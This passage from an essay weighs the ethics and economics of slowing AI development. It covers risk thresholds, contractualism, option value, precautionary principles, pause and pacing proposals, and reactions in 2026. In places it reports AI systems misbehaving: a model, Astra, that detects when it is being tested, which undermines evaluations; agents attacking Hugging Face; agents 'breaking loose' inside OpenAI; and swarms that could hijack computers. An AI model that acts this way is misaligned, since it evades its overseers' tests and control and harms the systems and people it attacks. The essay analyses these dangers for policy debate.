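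Unlike the roulette player, AI companies can offer a serious reason for imposing the risk. On McCarthy's view, that reason might be enough if the benefits were large and the danger small. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines the related view that people may impose risks if they compensate those whose rights they infringe. It finds serious practical problems with this view, and extinction adds another, because nobody would be left to compensate.

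Holm thinks the right against risk may be untenable unless someone can explain where the threshold lies. Safety regulators set thresholds anyway, and in Britain they treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as about the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread over the years to 2100, comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within that limit. The specialists' 3 percent comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit. But regulators are stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once, and even below the limit they expect operators to reduce the risk as far as they reasonably can.

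The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent risk of human extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls this number his "Faust parameter". Häggström gives no limit of his own, but warns against applying one to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Aaronson avoids this mistake because his figure covers AI development as a whole, but a company could easily make it by judging each model alone.

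### What each person could reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, which weighs these claims without adding them up. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. This test compares the strongest objection that any single person has to each option. Preventing one death therefore takes priority over preventing a million headaches, because no individual's objection to a headache is as strong as an objection to dying.

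Contractualists disagree about what counts as an objection when nobody knows who will be harmed. *Ex ante* contractualism, which Johann Frick defends, bases objections on each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while *ex post* contractualism bases them on what finally happens to someone.

Suppose humanity must launch superintelligence now or never. The launch has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person 20 extra years. An old man with 10 years left would expect to live 0.7 × 30 = 21 years after a launch, a gain of 11. A young woman with 60 years left would expect to live 0.7 × 80 = 56, a loss of four. On the *ex ante* version, his objection to not launching is stronger than hers to launching, so the launch seems justified. On the *ex post* version, she could lose 60 years if the launch kills everyone, while he could lose only the 20 extra years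 if nobody launches. Her objection is then stronger, so the launch is wrong.

So contractualism doesn't automatically favour caution. If a successful launch gave everyone 1,400 years, nobody could object on the *ex ante* version, because even the young woman's prospects would improve. This version also gives no extra weight to extinction. A technology that is certain to kill 8,000 people at random gives each person the same risk of death as one with a 1 in a million chance of killing all eight billion. If only each person's own prospects count, the two are equally bad, even though the second could end humanity.

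The *ex post* version has a different problem. It seems to forbid flying, because a farmer killed by a falling plane loses far more than any passenger would lose by taking the train. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions by counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. Such a view could allow air travel, where the risk to each farmer is tiny, and still give the young woman a strong objection to a 30 percent chance of death.

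### Waiting to find out

Another argument for caution is that a launch can't be undone, while a delay leaves the choice open. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land.

Suppose a company can launch a system this year or next. There is a 90 percent chance that it is safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 100 a year. If it is dangerous, launching it causes a permanent loss of 1,000. A test that takes a year will show which it is. Over the two years, the expected results are:

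launch now = 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80

wait, then launch only if safe = 0.9 × 100 = 90

Waiting is slightly better, although the system is probably safe. Without the test, a launch next year would be worth 90 − 100 = −10, so all the value of waiting comes from what the company learns. The result also depends on irreversibility. If the company could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 100, launching now would be worth 170, which is clearly better than waiting.

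The quality of the test can reverse the answer. Suppose that half of all dangerous systems pass it:

| | Catastrophe costs 1,000 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80 | −20 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 90 | 90 |
| Wait for a test that half of dangerous systems pass | 40 | −10 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 |

With the bad test and the smaller catastrophe, the company should launch now. With the larger catastrophe, it shouldn't launch until somebody invents a better test.

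Häggström argues that current tests have this flaw. Their results can be trusted only if the system isn't deceiving the testers, and whether it deceives people is one of the things the testers need to find out. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The release may not lead to anything terrible, but OpenAI gave up the option of waiting before it had learned whether Astra was safe.

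The people who die during the wait also lose something irreversible. Waiting preserves the option to launch later only for those who will be alive to use it, so for a woman who will die in November, it is the same as never launching. This doesn't refute the calculation, which already counts her loss among the 90 units of expected benefit that the company gives up in the first year. But it means irreversibility alone can't decide between caution and haste. If a delay turns out to be a mistake, the survivors can end it and do better next time, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction.

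### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle turns this concern for irreversible harm into a rule. A mild version, which governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection. A stronger version, which scientists and activists wrote at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Häggström similarly says that AI developers should show that the risk is small before they release a model.

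The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who applies it to a new drug must block the drug, because it might kill people. But blocking the drug might also kill people, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, usually those of leaving things as they are.

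His objection is clearly strong in the case of AI. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argues that anyone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should expect AI to bring it much sooner, so delay would also leave people to die. A reader replied that narrower AI could do much of the medical work, so we don't have to choose between building everything and stopping everything. If that is right, a careful regulator can avoid Sunstein's dilemma by choosing the less dangerous way to get the same benefit.

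Sunstein still supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, under which it can make sense to spend heavily to avoid the worst outcome, especially when nobody can estimate its probability. He insists on also counting the precaution's expense and any harm it does, including any catastrophe it might cause. The Irish Times column, which first appeared in the Financial Times, similarly argues that slowing down is rational because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It adds that even without extinction, rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough.

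The philosopher Max More proposed the opposite default in 2004. His proactionary principle places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict it. They must account for the opportunities a restriction would destroy, rely on evidence instead of popular fears, and choose measures in proportion to the danger. This is close to what accelerationists want, and it suits technologies whose faults people can find and fix. But for superintelligence, it could delay restrictions until a disaster provided the proof of danger.

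The priorities More set don't all favour haste. He would deal with immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones, which favours patients who are dying now. But he would also put irreversible effects before temporary ones, which favours preventing extinction.

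## Ways of slowing AI and what each gives up

Proposals to slow AI range from a worldwide ban to a few extra weeks of testing. Most would not affect today's models. As 80,000 Hours points out, governments could stop work on anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT as they do now. People would give up the benefits that only better models can provide, for as long as the slowdown lasted.

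| Proposal | What it stops | For how long | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ban | More capable AI, the computing centres for it and research on better algorithms | No end date | Everything that only more capable AI could provide |
| 2023 pause | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Six months of progress |
| Pacing | Nothing outright, but it limits the speed | An extra year or two | The same benefits, a year or two later |
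| Pause before deployment | Release of a finished system | Months to a few years | Use of that system in the meantime |
| Protective technology first | Nothing, or only the most dangerous work | No fixed time | Whatever else the money and researchers would have produced |

Delaying frontier AI by a year would lead to about 1.9 million expected deaths under the earlier assumptions about medicine, with specialised tools exempt and no queues for trials. That figure could easily be ten times too high or too low, but it provides a common scale for comparing the proposals.

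### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes, however, that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They have suggested genetically engineering a team of exceptionally clever people to help the world reach it safely. In September 2026, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* on the economics blog Noahpinion, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting an American ban on superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone who worked on it.

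If the ban lasted 50 years, the expected loss would be about 93 million lives, or fewer if ordinary research found some of the same cures in the meantime. This estimate is based on a 50 percent chance that AI would deliver the cures. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the chance of getting the cures is only 1 percent, the expected loss falls to under 2 million. The expected loss from a ban therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, so the two sides can't agree on the loss before they settle their disagreement about the danger.

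The book's website addresses the lost cures in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI*. It recommends brain preservation to people who hope superintelligence will make them immortal, because it says the odds are better and nobody else has to share the risk. But preservation does little for patients who want to be well next year, and nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

### The six-month pause of 2023

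The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause of at least six months, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused. If a pause had delayed everything by six months, it would have led to about 900,000 expected deaths on the same assumptions.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he questions what anyone would have done with the extra months. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom warns that pausing too early can also do lasting damage, because people conclude that the pause was pointless and are less willing to pause when it would help.

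Some preparations for advanced AI can be made without a dangerous model to study. *We're not ready*, a forum post in favour of a worldwide pause, argues that information security good enough to protect advanced AI could take years to build. Governments could also use a pause to train inspectors and write laws. The post expresses less confidence in a partial pause, which some developers would ignore.

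### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's September essay makes a milder proposal, that companies keep training their models but improve them more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI now does much of the work of building the next AI. The other is the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

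He proposes three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that includes China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he would spend the time on better security and monitoring, alignment (making models pursue the goals their makers intend), research into what happens inside models, and tests that are harder for a model to evade.

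Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Yet Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A two-year delay would mean about 3.7 million expected deaths, or 0.05 percent of the world's eight billion people, so it would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.05 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary shouldn't accept any delay. But even someone who is certain that AI will end all death, and so counts 62 million deaths for each year of delay, should accept two years in exchange for a cut of about 1.6 points.

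A limit on speed also requires a way to measure speed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has published a plan for keeping AI under human control that depends on such a limit, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. OpenAI has since suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models score lower. But OpenAI measures perplexity before a model's later training, so a company could keep to the limit and still make its models more capable by training them afterwards to use tools or work in teams.

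In November Amodei proposed a simpler limit, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before building its successor without human involvement. A 90-day wait would cut the speed of progress by three-quarters if a model could build its successor in 30 days, but by only a quarter if it needed 270 days. The rule would therefore slow AI most when AI is improving fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people most need time.

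Some economists and technologists doubt that AI will soon improve itself at such speeds. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion*, published on Noahpinion, summarizes the writer Ramez Naam's argument that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each advance takes more money and computing power than the last. METR, which had access to unpublished Anthropic data, guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration. If Naam is right, there is less reason for a waiting period, but it would also give up very little, because no model would be ready to build its successor alone.

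Mowshowitz objects from the opposite side, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best safety practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an extra year spent improving them might not reduce the danger much, and the people who died during that year would have lost their chance to benefit from AI for little in return.

### Holding back a finished system

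Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" strategy puts the pause between building a system and releasing it. Amodei's idea of checkpoints is similar. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to show that it was safe in specified ways before developing it further, or before releasing it.

This kind of pause would be the hardest to maintain politically. If a finished model had already found a promising treatment in tests, patients would know what they were waiting for, whereas nobody can say which patients would have benefited from a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would be like the drug company with the full warehouse, and its rivals might be only months behind.

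Withholding a system from the public also doesn't make it harmless. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report, in a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that agents had been breaking loose inside OpenAI since May. A developer could also use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, so the danger might grow while its release is delayed. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next model's capabilities. This addresses the risk, but two weeks is a short time to find a hidden fault.

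Other dangers might also grow during the pause. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. By then, weaker AI could be helping people make biological weapons, while new medicines would still be in trials. He takes this as a reason to keep the pause fairly short.

### Building protection first

People could change the order in which technologies arrive instead of slowing everything. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

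Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called the idea d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name plays on e/acc, and the "d" stands mainly for defence. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but doesn't trust the market to produce enough protection by itself. He would put more effort into things like vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that is hard to hack.

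Patients lose the least under this proposal and may even gain, since better vaccines save lives whether or not anyone builds a biological weapon. But money and researchers are limited. A biologist who designs air filters isn't looking for a cancer drug, so cancer patients lose something even without a ban.

D/acc works best when a technology clearly favours the defender. An air filter can't infect anyone, but an AI that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. It is also unclear what would count as protection against a superintelligence that could outthink the defenders. Buterin partly accepts this. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he described how d/acc could include a pause if legal liability for AI developers proved too weak. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from international bodies to keep running, so that in an emergency the world could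 cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

### How a slowdown can fail

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. The most familiar is that AI development moves to countries that never joined the agreement or to secret programmes in countries that did. An exemption for national security could move it into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it and developers might care more about weapons than cures. Patients at home would then wait longer for new treatments without anyone being safer.

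Companies could also keep buying chips during a pause. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and a three-year pause stops training but not chip manufacturing. The first model trained after the pause could use eight times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have trained models with two and four times as much first, and learned from each. The sudden jump might be more dangerous than the gradual increase.

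Banning the chips and the research on algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would prevent most of this. But enforcing the ban would require monitoring factories and data centres all over the world, and perhaps researchers' notebooks too. Bostrom fears that such monitoring could push the future towards totalitarianism. The broader a pause is, the harder it is to get around, but the more power it gives the authorities.

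A temporary stop might also become permanent. The worked case from Bostrom's model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Launching superintelligence immediately gives people an average of 700 more years, waiting 9.4 years gives them 910, and never launching leaves them with 40. If the wait has a chance q of never ending, it is still better than launching at once when

910 × (1 − q) + 40 × q > 700, so q < 24 percent

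The chance that a pause becomes permanent is therefore a reason to launch immediately if it is one in three, but not if it is one in ten. Writing an end date into the law would lower that chance, although legislators could extend the pause.

### Whether a pause would end the boom

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026) gives a reason to expect a pause in AI development to become permanent. The post argues that AI improves as chips get cheaper and investors spend more on them. Cheaper chips help only slowly, so most recent progress has come from investment. Rapid progress attracts investment, which produces more progress. If a pause broke this cycle, investors would be scared off and the money would be hard to bring back. The writer therefore expects a pause to cause an AI winter, a long period with little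 funding, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

Suppose that investment triples the computing power used for the largest models each year, and that cheaper chips raise it by a further third, for a fourfold increase overall. A hundredfold increase then takes about 3.3 years. If spending stops growing, the same increase takes about 16 years with cheaper chips alone. On these invented figures, a pause meant to last one year would delay progress by about 13 years, and expected deaths would rise from 1.9 million to about 24 million.

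Those who want a short pause should take this possibility seriously. Still, it would delay AI by 13 years rather than end it. AI funding also collapsed in the 1970s and late 1980s, and it recovered both times. The argument also leaves out better algorithms, which let developers get more from the chips they have.

The market's reaction in September gives it some support. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 percent after Amodei's essay, although he had not asked anyone to stop training. The investor Gene Munster thought the fall excessive because he expected companies to slow only from "200 mph" to 195. Hock Tan, who runs the chip company Broadcom, said the debate hadn't changed his view of long-term demand, since customers increasingly need chips to run existing models. Tan sells those chips, but his point is sound, because a company with paying customers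 can earn money during a pause. Most AI companies of the 1980s could not do that for long.

An AI winter would also reduce the danger from unused computing power, because companies that had lost their investors wouldn't buy three years' worth of extra chips. Opponents of a pause may worry about either outcome, but they shouldn't give both full weight.

### The reaction in September 2026

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly said they agreed with Amodei. President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax" and said only China was happy about a slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for advanced AI, sided with Trump. He promised the president, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," during a phone call on stage at a conference in Los Angeles.

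Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Smaller developers had the same worry. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. He expected an industry-wide freeze to give the market to whoever was ahead when it started. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, money and customers.

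How far they are right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a rival's scores 80, and both gain 40 points a year, which puts the rival six months behind. A freeze keeps the gap at 20 points. Halving everyone's speed also keeps it at 20 points, but the rival then needs a year to reach the leader's present level. If the law instead stops everyone at 110 points until they prove their models are safe, the leader gets there in three months and the rival draws level in nine. A slowdown is therefore worse for smaller companies than a safety requirement of this kind, unless they can't afford the proof.

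The objection about China is harder to answer. If America slowed down and Chinese laboratories didn't, American companies would lose their lead and the world would gain much less time. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI won't escape human control. Amodei accepts that any agreement must either ensure that cheating is detected or be so limited that cheating wouldn't threaten anyone's survival. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than an improved algorithm, so cheating is easier to detect under a limit on computing power than under a limit on research.

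Since October, the companies have done more to prepare for a slowdown than to carry one out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, impose the waiting period on self-improvement, and let regulators block models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of them. La Nación reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety.

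Six weeks is between 6 and 12 percent of the year or two that Amodei asked for. 80,000 Hours recounts that OpenAI had earlier paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But by early December it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. *We Did Warn You*, a satirical piece by therandomarchivist (2026), sets these essays beside an October Washington Post report that found little evidence of an industry-wide slowdown after earlier calls for restraint.

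### Who holds back and who prevents

Anthropic's six-week delay is an omission, because the company chose not to train its own model yet and stopped nobody else from training one. A law that let regulators block other companies' models would need a stronger justification, because it would prevent those companies from offering something people want.

The omissions are easier to justify but achieve less. If a laboratory with a four-month lead stops for a year, its rivals pass it after four months, and the world gets advanced AI at most four months later. The shorter delay means fewer lives lost but also less safety gained. 80,000 Hours thinks no company wants to slow down first because it would lose customers, investors and researchers without making anyone much safer.

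The blogger Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but objects to telling careful companies and employees to stop even if others don't. He worries that this would leave the world less prepared if no worldwide pause came. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. The distinction between doing and allowing harm supports him, because a laboratory that builds a lethal system does harm, while one that stops only fails to prevent a rival from doing it.

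Governments have already shown that they can block access to an AI model. In June the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. The campaigner Liron Shapira said that officials had acted "like a clown show", but in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable* he welcomed the order as proof that a government can stop an AI model. Prakash Narayanan, a host of the programme on which Shapira spoke, worried that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful. A useful precedent is a weak justification for a badly reasoned order that takes a working model away from people who were using it.

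An agreement between companies falls between the two. Each signatory holds back its own models in return for a promise, meant to be binding, that the others will do the same. That mutual commitment also creates legal risk. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made a deal to slow AI down in violation of antitrust law. The customers said the deal would delay improvements to the AI subscriptions they pay for. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support, and had suggested limited antitrust exemptions for safety work.

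The customers still have the service they signed up for, and by most accounts of harm, slower improvement takes nothing from them. On the counterfactual account, it harms them if the companies would otherwise have given them better models sooner. Antitrust law generally follows the counterfactual account, comparing what customers get with what competition would have given them. It doesn't require anyone to have lost something they already had.
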